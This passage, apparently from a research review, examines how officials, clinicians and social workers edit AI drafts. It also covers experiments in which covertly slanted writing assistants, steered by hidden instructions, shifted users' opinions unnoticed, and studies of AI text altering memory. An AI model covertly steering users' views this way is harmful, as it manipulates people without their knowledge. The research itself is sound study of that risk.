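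Chat logs from Washington state show the same kind of use on a smaller scale. OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) compares one log with the resulting email. A City of Bellingham employee asked ChatGPT for a "sympathetic response" to a senior citizen, and the reply included text from the chatbot. The mayors of Bellingham and nearby Everett encourage staff to use AI and stress that staff review the results.

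### Doctors who could start from a blank page

At the Dutch hospital where clinicians kept 86% of an AI-drafted reply, most replies did not start from an AI draft. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* covers 919 replies that 100 clinicians sent over 16 weeks in 2024. The software showed each clinician the patient's message and a draft answer, and the clinician chose to start from the draft or a blank reply. Clinicians could not send a draft straight to the patient.

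They wrote 390 replies (42%) from scratch. For another 302 (33%), they started from the draft but discarded nearly all of it. They kept a substantial part of the draft in the remaining 227 (25%), and the 86% median applies only to this group.

The 302 replies are hard to interpret because the study's two measures of overlap between draft and reply give very different results. The typical reply had about 1% in common with the draft by one measure and 58% by the other, compared with 16% for replies that clinicians wrote from scratch. Some of the drafts' wording may therefore have survived in replies that the researchers treated as rewritten.

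The timings suggest that clinicians did read the drafts. Those who kept much of a draft spent a median of 53 seconds between opening the message and starting the reply, compared with 34 seconds for those who started from a blank reply. The first group then wrote faster, so both took about two and a half minutes in total. Neurologists started from the draft 95% of the time and oncologists 21%, although every department gave the model the same instructions.

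### Benefits staff in Colorado

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with adjudicators, the officials who decide unemployment benefit claims in Colorado. When a worker and a former employer disagree about why the job ended, an adjudicator sends them follow-up questions before deciding. The researchers built a tool to draft these questions.

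It worked in two stages. One model read the claim and suggested topics, such as an accusation that the worker had fallen asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator chose from these topics and could add instructions. A second model then drafted questions, which the adjudicator could reword, delete or add to.

Eight adjudicators worked through 200 old claims. Each used the tool in some weeks but not in others, and the researchers assigned every claim to two people with the tool and two without. This produced 788 sets of questions. Six people from the agency's quality assurance team and senior management then compared sets written for the same claim and chose the better one to send, without knowing whether the adjudicators had used the tool.

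Adjudicators used the model's draft unchanged 22% of the time and threw it out 1% of the time. They edited the rest, and reviewers strongly preferred the edited sets to the model's own. On average, adjudicators finished only four seconds sooner with the tool than without it, which is consistent with how often they edited its drafts. One adjudicator said the tool was "pretty cool overall" but doubted that it saved much time.

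Several features of the trial probably encouraged careful work. Managers helped choose the participants, who were fairly experienced, had no backlog to clear, and knew that researchers were studying them. The reviewers also compared questions that adjudicators wrote without the tool during the trial with those the agency had originally sent for the claims, and preferred the trial versions 56% of the time and the originals 26%. Adjudicators were doing better than usual even without AI, so in a busy office the share of unedited drafts might well exceed 22%.

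### Students who audited a chatbot

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) found much lighter editing in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* They asked 71 university students to test a shopping chatbot for failures such as unsafe advice. The students worked for 12 minutes without AI help and 12 minutes with it, in random order. In the AI-assisted period, one program suggested ways to provoke the chatbot, a second judged whether it had failed, and a third drafted the report. Students made no edits to 150 of the 160 reports they submitted when the drafting program was available.

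| Editors | Text | Used as drafted | Edited | Discarded or nearly all removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colorado adjudicators | Questions to claimants and employers | 22% | 77% | 1% |
| Students auditing a chatbot | Reports of failures | 94% | 6% | None |
| Dutch clinicians who started from a draft | Replies to patients | Not reported | 43% kept a substantial part | 57% |

The students had good reasons not to edit the reports. They were trying to find as many failures as they could in a short time, and editing left less time to search. Most had never done this kind of work, and nobody's benefits or treatment depended on the result.

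Many of the adjudicators could also compare the drafts with their own collections of standard questions, which they had built over years and copied and adapted for each claim. A draft that omitted one of those questions would look incomplete to them. Spell was an experienced manager but probably had no such reference for water fees. If this explains the difference, editorial review works best when the official could have written the document without help. This is only a plausible guess, because the settings differ in many other ways, including the quality of the drafts.

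### Social workers and the time they spend checking

Social workers who use transcription tools fall somewhere between these groups. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 39 frontline social workers and senior managers in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, according to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*. Parker, who works at the institute, writes that social workers take full responsibility for what the tools produce. Some spent a few minutes checking a transcript or summary, and others spent hours.

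Most of the social workers interviewed liked the tools, and they had good reason to, since Parker says social workers spend only about a fifth of their working week face to face with the people they support. If checking can take hours, though, the time saved depends on how thoroughly each person checks. Parker wants managers to protect some of the saved time for review instead of giving social workers more cases. The interviews include no measure of how often social workers edited the drafts, and nobody compared the drafts with the records that social workers approved.

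### Wrong details

In one reply that the Dutch researchers published, a clinician corrected the AI draft's wording and advice and added information it had left out. The draft told a patient that norovirus can remain in the stool for up to three weeks after symptoms, and that it would be best to send the sample after that. The clinician's version began with sympathy about the stomach flu, advised waiting four weeks, named the test that the sample was for, and explained what would happen if the result was high.

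Such examples show that clinicians can find flaws but not how often they do. Researchers can count the mistakes that reviewers miss only if they know where the mistakes are. Biro and colleagues planted errors in their study, and the doctors missed most of them. Some approved a faulty reply without changing a word.

A test of AI-drafted discharge notes for emergency patients was more encouraging, as five of six physicians removed the one fabrication. But the test was very small, and that fabrication may have been easy to spot. In the comparison of 100 hospital-stay summaries, those that began as AI drafts still contained more invented detail after editing than those drafted by doctors. The difference was small, so the result mostly shows that editing did not remove every invention.

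Social workers also told the Ada Lovelace researchers about serious mistakes they had caught, from "gibberish" in place of names to false reports of suicidal thoughts. These accounts show that some of them check carefully. But social workers could only report mistakes they knew about, so the interviews would miss any false statement that they signed without noticing.

The Kingsland mistakes were found because Hsieh took an interest in the texts and asked someone with the right knowledge. The zoning error and the annual fee are ordinary errors of fact, and neither depends on how the ordinance frames data centres or water safety. They show that Spell's review was not thorough enough, but not whether a thorough reviewer would have kept the rules ChatGPT chose.

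The students seem to have accepted many false alarms. The program that judged the chatbot's answers flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, and in 264 of those the student recorded the same type of failure the program had chosen. The researchers, however, counted only 51 of the 310 attempts to provoke a failure as successful. The two counts may be based on different definitions of failure, but one student complained that the program "wanted to over report", and another that it flagged safe conversations.

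### Missing points

The Colorado trial provides the best evidence that drafts can remind people of things they would have forgotten. Adjudicators asked an average of 4.3 questions with the tool and 3.8 without it. Half said it often or sometimes helped them identify topics they might have missed, and the other half said it rarely did.

Two adjudicators said the tool often helped. They asked 1.1 more questions on average with it, and the reviewers strongly preferred their assisted question sets to the ones they wrote alone. The reviewers had clearly favoured other adjudicators' questions over those these two wrote without the tool, but that gap disappeared when the two used it. Defenders of review predict this result, though with only two people it could reflect something particular to them.

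More worryingly, a draft may distract its editor from a point it omits. The Colorado study partly tests this, because the reviewers judged complete sets of questions against the claim, so a set that missed the crucial issue should have lost. In 750 comparisons between assisted and unaided sets, the reviewers had no clear preference overall. So the drafts don't appear to have made adjudicators miss important questions more often than they would have alone, unless gains on some claims hid losses on others.

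The students also tried more kinds of attack on the chatbot with AI help, an average of 3.3 each, up from 2.5. But six students said that the suggestions had anchored them, and one of these reported writing new prompts in "a similar style" after using a few of the program's. Twenty-four others credited the program with ideas that they might not have had.

An earlier study, by Choi and colleagues in 2024, found a comparable trade-off with documents. Experts who were given AI-suggested lists of topics for analysing policy texts worked faster and kept the lists largely as given. The AI's lists overlapped considerably with those that experts made alone but missed some topics specific to a document. Models have improved greatly since then, so their lists may now have fewer gaps.

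### Framing

Workplace studies rarely measure whether editors keep a draft's framing. Most count edits or errors, and a clerk could make many edits to the library minutes and correct their errors without changing the framing.

Whether a chatbot's answer is a minor slip or a critical failure is partly a matter of judgment, and the rating affects what a reader does about the report. In the flagged exchanges, the students' severity ratings matched the program's 81% of the time. The students rated 43% of exchanges as high or critical with AI help and 14% without it.

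The students may have reported more serious failures because there were more to report, rather than because the software made them see the same answers as more serious. The software also suggested better attacks, and the share that succeeded rose from 4.4% to 16.5%. The success rate and severe ratings both increased by a factor of between three and four. Park and colleagues also point out that the students had all three programs at once, so the study can't isolate the effect of the one that judged severity. A cleaner test would give two groups the same chatbot answers and show only one group the program's rating.

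In Colorado, framing would most likely show up in the suggested topics. For example, a worker might quit over short staffing on the night shift, and the employer might reply that the worker had been caught asleep on duty. The claim becomes a dispute over conduct if the questions are about the accusation, and over working conditions if they are about staffing. An adjudicator could improve three questions about the accusation and never ask whether the worker had complained about staffing.

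Magesh and colleagues found that adjudicators consistently used the topics that the first model suggested. They treat the adjudicators' edits, and the reviewers' preference for the edited questions, as evidence against automation bias. This evidence is convincing for the wording and choice of individual questions, but less so for the topics, because the adjudicators did most of their editing after choosing the topics. Still, the reviewers could have marked down questions that pursued the wrong issue, and they did not prefer the sets that adjudicators wrote without the tool.

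The trial's design would allow a more direct test. Each claim went to two people with the tool and two without, so researchers could compare the topics each person asked about. If both assisted adjudicators asked about sleeping on duty and both unaided ones asked about staffing, the draft probably influenced the first pair's choice of topic, even if reviewers rated all four sets of questions equally good. One such claim could be a coincidence, but a consistent pattern across 200 would not be. Magesh and colleagues compared the quality and length of the questions, not their topics.

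They suggest that the tool could make decisions more consistent between adjudicators, which matters because a claimant's benefits shouldn't depend on who handles the case. But two adjudicators can agree because both noticed the important issue, which would help a claimant with an unusual reason for leaving a job, or because both followed the same list, which could hurt that claimant.

The evidence from Kingsland is mixed. ChatGPT proposed the fee resolution and the staff guide, and at that point Spell only said yes. The software therefore influenced which documents the city would consider, as well as how they read. It is impossible to know whether Spell would have thought of them anyway. By contrast, Spell decided how to frame the email to Floore about the missing hearing, asking ChatGPT to reword it without making it sound as if the city had broken the law. Some of the data centre ordinance's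 framing probably came from people too, because Spell had started from rules that another Georgia county had proposed.

### A slant that no single record reveals

A reviewer who looks at one document at a time cannot see some kinds of framing. Sam Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics (LSE), had AI models summarise two versions of care records that differed only in the person's gender. According to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), Google's Gemma model played down women's physical and mental health problems compared with men's, and used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often in summaries about men. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference, so the slant depends on the model. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

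In an invented example, one summary says Mr Smith "has complex needs and is unable to manage the stairs", and another says Mrs Smith "copes at home but finds the stairs difficult". Both could describe a person who gets upstairs only with help. A social worker who knows Mrs Smith might accept the second summary as fair, especially if Mrs Smith is proud of coping. A manager who uses the two summaries to decide who gets a carer first would probably choose Mr Smith.

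A slant in wording may be too small for anyone to notice in a few summaries. Suppose a model uses "complex" in 30 of every 100 summaries about men and in 22 of every 100 about women with identical needs. A social worker who reviews ten summaries about women will see the word about twice, compared with about three times in ten summaries about similar men. Chance could easily produce that gap. To find the slant, someone has to compare hundreds of summaries, or run the same record through the model twice, as Rickman did.

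No social worker edited Rickman's summaries, so the study doesn't show how much of the slant would reach the official record. Parker thinks persistent gender bias might be harder for social workers to spot than plainly inaccurate content. This seems likely, because a social worker can check an invented suicidal thought against their memory of the visit, but has no summary of the same case with the woman changed to a man to compare.

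*Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies*, an article from the British Association of Social Workers, reports that some social workers interviewed by the Ada Lovelace researchers worried that transcription tools removed their professional judgment and voice. It says many others saw the tools as an improvement to their existing practice.

They may be describing different uses of the same software. Some social workers record a visit and ask for a summary, some want only the transcript, and some dictate notes while travelling between appointments. A social worker who dictates notes decides what to mention first and what to leave out before the software works on them. A social worker who asks for a summary of a recorded visit sees the software's selection first, and has to remember what else seemed important.

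## Whether editors come to share the draft's views

A social worker who signs a summary saying that Mrs Smith "copes at home" may still believe that she needs a carer. The summary is slanted, but the social worker can argue for more help at the next case meeting. It would be worse if editing the summary had also persuaded the social worker that Mrs Smith copes, because then nobody at the meeting would know that she needs a carer.

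The experiment by Röttger and colleagues comes closest to this situation, but it can't show whether editors changed their minds. Writers rated their agreement with each proposition before the AI wrote anything, and the researchers then studied how other people read the two texts. Writers who said the AI paragraph reflected their opinion better may have found it a clearer statement of the view they already held, or their view may have become slightly firmer. The best evidence on writers' own opinions comes from experiments in which an assistant suggests text while people write.

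### A post about social media

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, reported the experiment that started this line of research. They asked 1,506 people in the US to write at least five sentences in a mock Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had a GPT-3 assistant like the one Bhat and colleagues later used, and could accept its suggestions word by word.

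The researchers had the assistant argue for social media with half of these writers and against it with the other half. They did this by adding hidden instructions to the model's input, one before the post and another just before the writer's latest sentence. They included the second because, without it, the model tended to go along with anyone who argued strongly for the other side.

Another 500 people then judged the posts sentence by sentence. Writers with the positive assistant were about twice as likely as people writing alone to argue that social media is good, and writers with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Haste explains some of this. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), people who finished in under 160 seconds moved 0.38 points towards the assistant's side. Those who took four to six minutes, which is plenty of time to write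 five sentences, still moved 0.20.

Everyone then answered survey questions, including whether social media is good for society. Of the people who had written alone, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had used the positive assistant. The critical assistant moved answers the other way by a similar amount.

The writers' opinions moved less than their posts did. The posts shifted by about 0.5 standard deviations and the survey answers by about 0.2. The two measures differ enough that the comparison is rough, but it suggests that writers took on less than half of the slant in their text.

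Only 10% of the writers whose views the assistant supported thought its suggestions were unbalanced. Among those whose views it opposed, 30% did, and only about 20% thought it had influenced their argument.

Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for opinions before the task, because people who have just stated a view may feel bound to stick to it. They could therefore compare the randomly assigned groups, but not track how any one person's opinion changed. At the end, they asked people what they had believed beforehand. These answers also leaned slightly towards the assistant's side, so people may misremember their own earlier views.

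### Standardised tests, fracking and the death penalty

Several of the same researchers extended this work in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total. They published the results in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026).

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on the use of standardised tests in education. One group wrote alone. Another had an assistant based on GPT-3.5, which suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. A third read a list of AI-written arguments for testing, then wrote without an assistant. Everyone then answered a survey that hid the question about testing among unrelated ones.

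People who wrote with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone, on a scale where 1 meant no, 3 meant not sure and 5 meant yes. A shift of half a point could mean half the writers moved one step, for example from "not sure" to leaning towards yes, and the rest didn't move.

The people who read the list of arguments changed their attitudes less, according to Cornell University's press release *AI assistants can sway writers' attitudes, even when they're watching for bias* (2026).

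The second experiment filled the gap that Jakesch and colleagues had left. The researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task, so they could measure how far each person's views moved. Each participant wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now based on GPT-4, leaned liberal on the death penalty and modified organisms and conservative on voting rights and fracking. People who wrote with the assistant moved towards its position, while those who wrote alone did not change their views.

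The researchers report shifts across topics and political leanings, so the assistant was probably not just telling people what they were already inclined to think. This also partly answers a doubt about the 2023 experiment, which used a topic on which many people have no settled opinion.

About three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. So at most about a quarter noticed the slant, and probably fewer, since some of that quarter may have had no opinion. Most participants also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

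The researchers expected that telling people about the bias would help, as similar warnings have done in research on misinformation. They warned some participants before they wrote and others straight afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift. With 1,097 people split across four topics and several groups, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit, but it would probably have detected a warning that removed most of the effect.

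Williams-Ceci wonders whether people need the warning alongside each suggestion. Röttger's study tried something close to this, with pop-ups that writers had to acknowledge just before editing and again before choosing a text. The pop-ups didn't work, but the researchers counted edits, not changes of opinion.

Warnings have worked elsewhere. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants judged whether tissue samples showed disease by whether dark or light cells were more common. They judged 60 samples with AI advice and then 25 alone, to test whether they would keep making the AI's kind of mistake. Participants who were warned that the AI could be wrong did so less. Anyone who doubted the AI's advice could look at the cells again, whereas someone who doubts a sentence about the death penalty has nothing to look at. If that explains the difference,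 warnings will help officials more with wrong names and dates than with framing.

### Why writing might change the writer

Two findings count against the simplest explanation, that the suggestions contained good arguments. Someone who had never thought about how tests can reveal neglected pupils might reasonably become more favourable to testing after reading about it, but then the list of arguments should have worked about as well as the assistant, and it did not. Jakesch and colleagues add that writers persuaded by arguments would have grown more one-sided as they wrote, but in their experiment the slant was there from the first sentence.

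Another possibility is that the writers deferred to the assistant. Most of the writers in the 2023 experiment thought it was knowledgeable, and even among those it disagreed with, only 15% said it lacked expertise. But the writers' comments gave little sign that they felt obliged to go along with it.

The researchers therefore suspect that the writing itself matters. Psychologists have long found that people who argue for a position tend to move towards it, a process called self-persuasion, and Williams-Ceci mentions three theories of how it could happen here. Under cognitive dissonance, people feel uneasy about having written something they don't believe, and they relieve the unease by coming to believe it. Under self-perception, people work out what they think partly by looking at what they have done, so a writer who sees an essay in favour of testing on the screen concludes that they favour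 testing. Under biased scanning, the writer spends five minutes thinking about one side, so points for that side come to mind when they take the survey.

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) bears on these theories. The study recruited 4,898 people through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. The researchers asked two groups of students to write in favour of a university policy that most of them opposed, such as higher tuition fees. They reminded one group that it was free to decline and simply told the other to write. A third group wrote about a neutral subject.

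| What the student wrote | Average change in support for the policy, in scale points |
| --- | --- |
| Essay for the policy, free to decline | +1.00 |
| Essay for the policy, as instructed | +0.97 |
| Neutral essay | +0.47 |

The students who argued for the policy moved about half a point further than those who wrote on something neutral. This effect is small to moderate, about 0.3 standard deviations, and it didn't vary much between laboratories. The neutral group also moved, perhaps because the students had started so close to the bottom of the scale, and without a comparison group the effect would have looked roughly twice as large.

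Surprisingly, it made no difference whether students had a choice about writing the essay. According to dissonance theory, a student who has to write it can blame the instruction and has no need to change their mind. Self-perception theory predicts much the same, because people learn nothing about their own beliefs from doing what they are told. The result fits biased scanning better, but it doesn't rule out dissonance. Students who had argued against their own view felt more conflicted than the neutral group whether or not they had a choice, and even the instructed students didn't feel entirely compelled.

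The finding matters for officials, who write records because their job requires it. On this evidence, thinking "I only wrote that because the committee needed minutes" would do little to protect a clerk from coming to share the draft's views.

It is less clear that the AI assistants worked through self-persuasion. In the preprint, Williams-Ceci and colleagues concluded that the assistant's influence came partly from leading people to put biased viewpoints into their own writing. In the published abstract, reprinted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, they say only that easier recall of the biased information does not fully explain the effect.

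The caution is justified because the assistant and the list differed in more than one way. People read the list once, before they began writing, whereas the assistant kept making suggestions fitted to the sentence in progress, and writers had to decide about each one. Any of these differences could explain why the assistant shifted people's views more than the list did, even if no one persuaded themselves by writing.

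The theory also doesn't easily explain the people who accepted none of the suggestions. They made up about 30% of the assisted group, and both Dolan and Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* report that their opinions shifted too. Williams-Ceci said attitudes shifted "even including" these people, which may mean only that the group's average still shifted when they were included. If their opinions didn't shift, the other 70% must have moved about 0.7 points on average to produce an overall average of half a point.

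If these writers' views did shift, there are two possible explanations. Merely seeing the suggestions may be enough, as Williams-Ceci thinks. Or the writers may have put the assistant's ideas in their own words and then been persuaded by their own writing, in the usual way. Many of the writers Bhat and colleagues studied reworded the assistant's ideas like this while feeling fully in control.

### From essays to case notes

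A change of opinion may not matter much for a committee clerk, who has no vote on the library and mainly needs to remember the discussion accurately for the minutes. It matters more when the person who signs the record also makes the decision. A social worker writes up the visit and then requests hours of care, and a city manager edits a draft ordinance on data centres and then deals with the developers.

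Several differences between these officials and the people in the experiments ought to make the effect smaller. The most obvious is that the researchers instructed the assistants to favor one side. In a sample that Jakesch and colleagues checked, 86% of the assistant's full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side. Case-note software has no such instruction, so any slant should be weaker and should move people less.

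Reading the draft may still shift editors' views a little. Matthew Shu and colleagues at Yale asked 1,912 people to read about a five-day general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests in 1968. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* reports that some read Wikipedia's account and others read a summary by GPT-4o, which the researchers had not told to lean either way. The summaries were accurate, but people who read them gave more liberal answers to social and political questions afterwards. The researchers call the effects modest.

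The summary is in some ways a better model of an official's draft than the essays, because it was complete, described an event, and had no planned bias. However, the participants only read it, and none of them had been in Seattle in 1919.

Editors who were present for what a draft describes should be less likely to adopt its views. In PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, Daniel Karell, who worked on the Yale study, says the effect probably depended on the events being unfamiliar. He predicts that the team would probably have found no effect if it had chosen the attacks of September 11, 2001, because many people already have strong views about them. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search pages, found that an AI summary's influence varied with people's familiarity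 with the issue and their general trust in AI.

The death penalty experiment is a reason not to rely too heavily on editors' prior knowledge to protect them from the draft's views. Many Americans have thought about the death penalty for years, and people who wrote about it were among those whose views shifted. But a social worker who watched Mrs Smith struggle with the stairs has specific knowledge of that visit, not just a general opinion, and can compare the word "copes" with what she saw.

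Expertise in AI seems less likely to help than knowledge of the case. A column in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, responds to the objection that the participants didn't understand the technology by arguing that expertise is no safeguard. A social worker can understand how a model predicts text without knowing that its summary has understated a particular woman's difficulties.

Editing also involves less writing than composing does. In the 2023 experiment, people wrote 63% of their sentences without help and partly wrote another 25%. The volunteers in Röttger's study left the AI paragraph untouched about three-quarters of the time. If people persuade themselves by producing arguments, an official who changes two words is most comparable to the group that read a list and shifted less. Careful editors who rewrite a paragraph in the draft's direction would then have more chance to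 persuade themselves than those who skim it. Rewriting it against the draft should have the opposite effect.

Officials' duty of neutrality could protect them from a draft's slant or make them less likely to notice it. They have practice in keeping their own opinions out of a record, and many would resist a draft that argued openly for something. But a neutral official has no view for the draft to contradict, and in the 2023 experiment people were three times as likely to notice the assistant's slant when it opposed their view. A clerk with no opinion on moving the library may therefore be the least likely to notice that the minute favours it.

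Other features of official work might make the effect stronger. The volunteers wrote an anonymous essay for a researcher, while an official signs a document that colleagues, managers and perhaps a court will read. Psychologists have found that describing something to a particular audience changes the writer's own impression of it, which they call the saying-is-believing effect. *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel* reviews this research, and *The Influence of Communication Modality on the "Saying-Is-Believing" Effect* describes the standard experiment. Participants read an ambiguous profile of a person and learn in passing whether their reader likes that person. They adjust their description to suit the reader, and their own later judgment of the person leans the same way.

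Writing a case note is similar. A social worker who knows that the manager is worried about the budget might describe Mrs Smith as coping rather well and come to believe it. This can happen without software, but none of these experiments tested whether it also happens when software slants the description and the official only approves it.

Officials may also have to defend the text. If an objector complains that "agreed to proceed" is too strong, the clerk has to think of reasons why the software's wording is fair. That is much closer than editing to what the students did when they wrote essays about tuition fees.

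Repeated exposure could also matter. Each participant used the assistant once, for a few minutes, but a social worker might correct several summaries a week from the same software. If the software regularly understates women's needs, the social worker would read dozens of mild understatements a year. Shu's team suggests that modest effects could add up for people who often use chatbots for factual information, though their experiment didn't test this.

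Researchers could test this with officials by adding one question to the two-draft design. They could show social workers a video of a home visit, give half of them a draft saying that Mrs Smith "copes" and half a draft saying that she is "unable" to manage, and after the editing ask how many hours of care she needs. A third group would write their own note. Suppose the "copes" group recommended 5 hours a week on average, the "unable" group 8, and the third group 7. The "copes" draft would then have lowered the recommendation by two hours and the "unable" draft would have raised it by one, even if every social worker had corrected the note until it was fair.

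### How long a change of mind lasts

The experiments provide almost no evidence on whether editors come to share a draft's views. Jakesch and colleagues surveyed participants a few minutes after the writing task. They thought the shift in opinion was probably temporary and no greater than people ordinarily experience from advertising. They still invited participants to read an explanation of the study and a neutral overview of the arguments afterwards, and 1,469 did.

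Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions weeks before the writing and again soon after it, so their study can't show whether people later returned to their original views. Williams-Ceci says it is unknown whether the shift lasts for weeks or months, or grows with repeated use. In the study of tissue samples, people carried the AI's bias into the 25 cases they judged alone, but this was all within a single session. Mussweiler and colleagues report anchoring that lasted a week, but it concerned judgments after a comparison with a number and may not apply to opinions.

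The effect may fade for officials. A social worker who visits Mrs Smith again next month will see the stairs again, which may correct any influence the first summary had on the social worker's views. Nobody in the experiments got a second look at what they were writing about.

But many decisions come soon after the record. If a social worker signs the summary at three o'clock and requests hours of care at four, she only has to share the draft's view for that hour for it to affect the care Mrs Smith receives.

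## Whether editors remember the event or the draft

If the summary has softened the social worker's view of Mrs Smith, she could still correct it from her memory of the visit. But after she signs, her memory might soften too, until she pictures Mrs Smith climbing the stairs slowly but without much trouble. She would then be checking the word "copes" against a memory it had already altered, and the word would seem accurate.

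The misinformation effect occurs when misleading information that a person receives after an event changes what they remember of it. In the classic demonstration, changing a verb was enough to produce the effect.

### Broken glass that nobody saw

In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), Loftus and Palmer showed 45 students seven short films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars were going. Estimates averaged 40.8 mph when the question used the words "smashed into each other", 34.0 mph with "hit", and 31.8 mph with "contacted". The cars' actual speed made much less difference. Four of the films showed staged collisions at known speeds, and estimates averaged 37.7 mph for a crash at 20 mph and 36.1 mph for one at 40 mph.

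This result alone doesn't show that anyone's memory changed. A student who can't decide between 30 and 40 may choose the number that better fits the verb. In a second experiment, the researchers showed 150 students a film with a four-second crash. They asked 50 students about the speed using "smashed", asked another 50 using "hit", and didn't ask the rest about speed. A week later, they asked all the students, "Did you see any broken glass?" The film contained none, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of those who hadn't been asked about speed.

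The "smashed" students had also estimated higher speeds, and faster crashes break more glass. But even among students who had estimated 6 to 10 mph, 27% of the "smashed" group and 9% of the "hit" group reported broken glass. Loftus and Palmer suggested that people merge what they saw with what they learn later, and eventually can't tell which details came from which source.

Most of the "smashed" group, 34 of 50, still answered correctly. Some who said yes may have forgotten the scene and made a sensible guess. That would be a smaller failure of memory, but a colleague who later asks an official what happened can't easily tell a guess from a recollection.

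"Smashed" is a fair word for a collision, just as "agreed to proceed" is a fair phrase for the library decision. The 1974 experiment is therefore closer to the problem of framing than much of the later research, in which researchers often planted plain falsehoods that a careful editor has some chance of catching.

### When the draft arrives

A first draft is a plausible source of the misinformation effect because the official meets it after the event, reads it attentively and has reason to trust it. *Self-delivered misinformation* (Stille, Norin and Sikström, 2017) describes experiments in which misleading statements about a car accident affected readers more when they seemed to come from a bystander than from the guilty driver or the driver's lawyer. Software that has the whole recording and no stake in the outcome probably looks more like the bystander.

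The software's speed is partly a protection, though, because editors can check a draft soon after the event. According to Stille and colleagues' review of earlier work, misleading information has a stronger effect when it comes long after the event. The usual explanation is that people reject a false detail when they notice that it contradicts their memory, which is easier when the memory is fresh. An officer who reads a draft five minutes after a traffic stop will probably notice the wrong colour of car, but a social worker who checks the drafts of Monday's visits on Friday is less likely to catch a similar mistake. Even a fresh memory helps only if the draft contradicts it, and "copes" may not contradict anything the social worker saw.

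Stille and colleagues' experiment suggests that people can correct an error immediately and still not fully return to what they first remembered. They showed 54 people, mostly students, a four-minute film of a kidnapping. Each participant then marked on a line how far they agreed with statements such as "The older man wears glasses." While one experimenter distracted them, another used hidden stickers to change three of their answers. The participants then had to explain the altered answers as if they were their own.

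Participants corrected 61% of the alterations, usually without suspecting a trick. One apologised, "I was sloppy when I filled this out." But only 17% of the corrected marks were exactly where the participant had first put them, and 64% had shifted towards the false answer. The average shift was small, under a centimetre on a line almost ten centimetres long, but it was in the direction that research on anchoring would predict.

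The alterations that participants left alone had a larger effect. On a second questionnaire, 68% of their answers on those points had moved towards the false version, while they changed only 19% of their answers on unaltered statements. The second questionnaire came minutes after the discussion, and some participants may just have wanted to be consistent, so the experiment can't show a lasting change in memory.

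The comparison is still useful for officials, because a signed AI-drafted report also presents wording the signer didn't write as the signer's own account. An officer who rereads a report before a hearing has little reason to doubt a sentence above their signature.

### Reading a faulty police report

*Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to AI-drafted police reports. In it, 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. Twenty-four hours later, they read an AI-generated police report on the incident, which was accurate for some and contained misinformation for others. They then took memory tests and rated how they perceived the incident.

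People who read the faulty report remembered the incident significantly less well and perceived it differently. The effects were larger among people who identified strongly with the police. Perhaps these readers trusted a police report more, which would fit the finding about the bystander and the lawyer. If so, officers could be more vulnerable to these effects than the average participant.

The researchers also tested two safeguards: having people actively review the report for errors, and showing them body-worn camera footage of the incident. Spearing and colleagues call the safeguards "largely effective" in the journal article and describe the protection as "partial" in a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026). Both descriptions can be true if the safeguards removed much of the harm but not all of it.

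This supports the view that review is enough, because looking for errors is a large part of a reviewer's job. It also differs from the experiments on opinions, in which warnings about a biased assistant did not help. People who look for errors have to compare each sentence with what they remember, whereas people who are warned are only told to be suspicious. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports a similar contrast from two experiments with 1,223 people, who read a misleading AI-written article. Warning them about AI beforehand lowered their trust in AI text in general but did not significantly reduce the article's influence, whereas debunking its specific claims helped.

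The participants, however, had only read a summary of the incident, and it may be easy to confuse the words of one text with those of another. An officer who was there remembers the hallway, the voices and who was standing where, and those memories could make a false sentence stand out. But the participants had the advantage of starting from a clear and accurate account, which nobody at a violent scene gets. They are probably most like a supervisor or prosecutor who hears about a case one day and reads the report the next.

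The footage may also work differently for an officer, who has already seen the incident once from nearly the same angle. The participants were seeing it for the first time, and the footage gave them a second source that didn't depend on the report.

Another limitation is that the study concerns errors, which reviewers could find. A report with the words "became aggressive" where a neighbour would have said "raised his voice" may contain no error. Spearing and colleagues' result is encouraging about wrong details but provides little evidence about accurate descriptions that lean one way.

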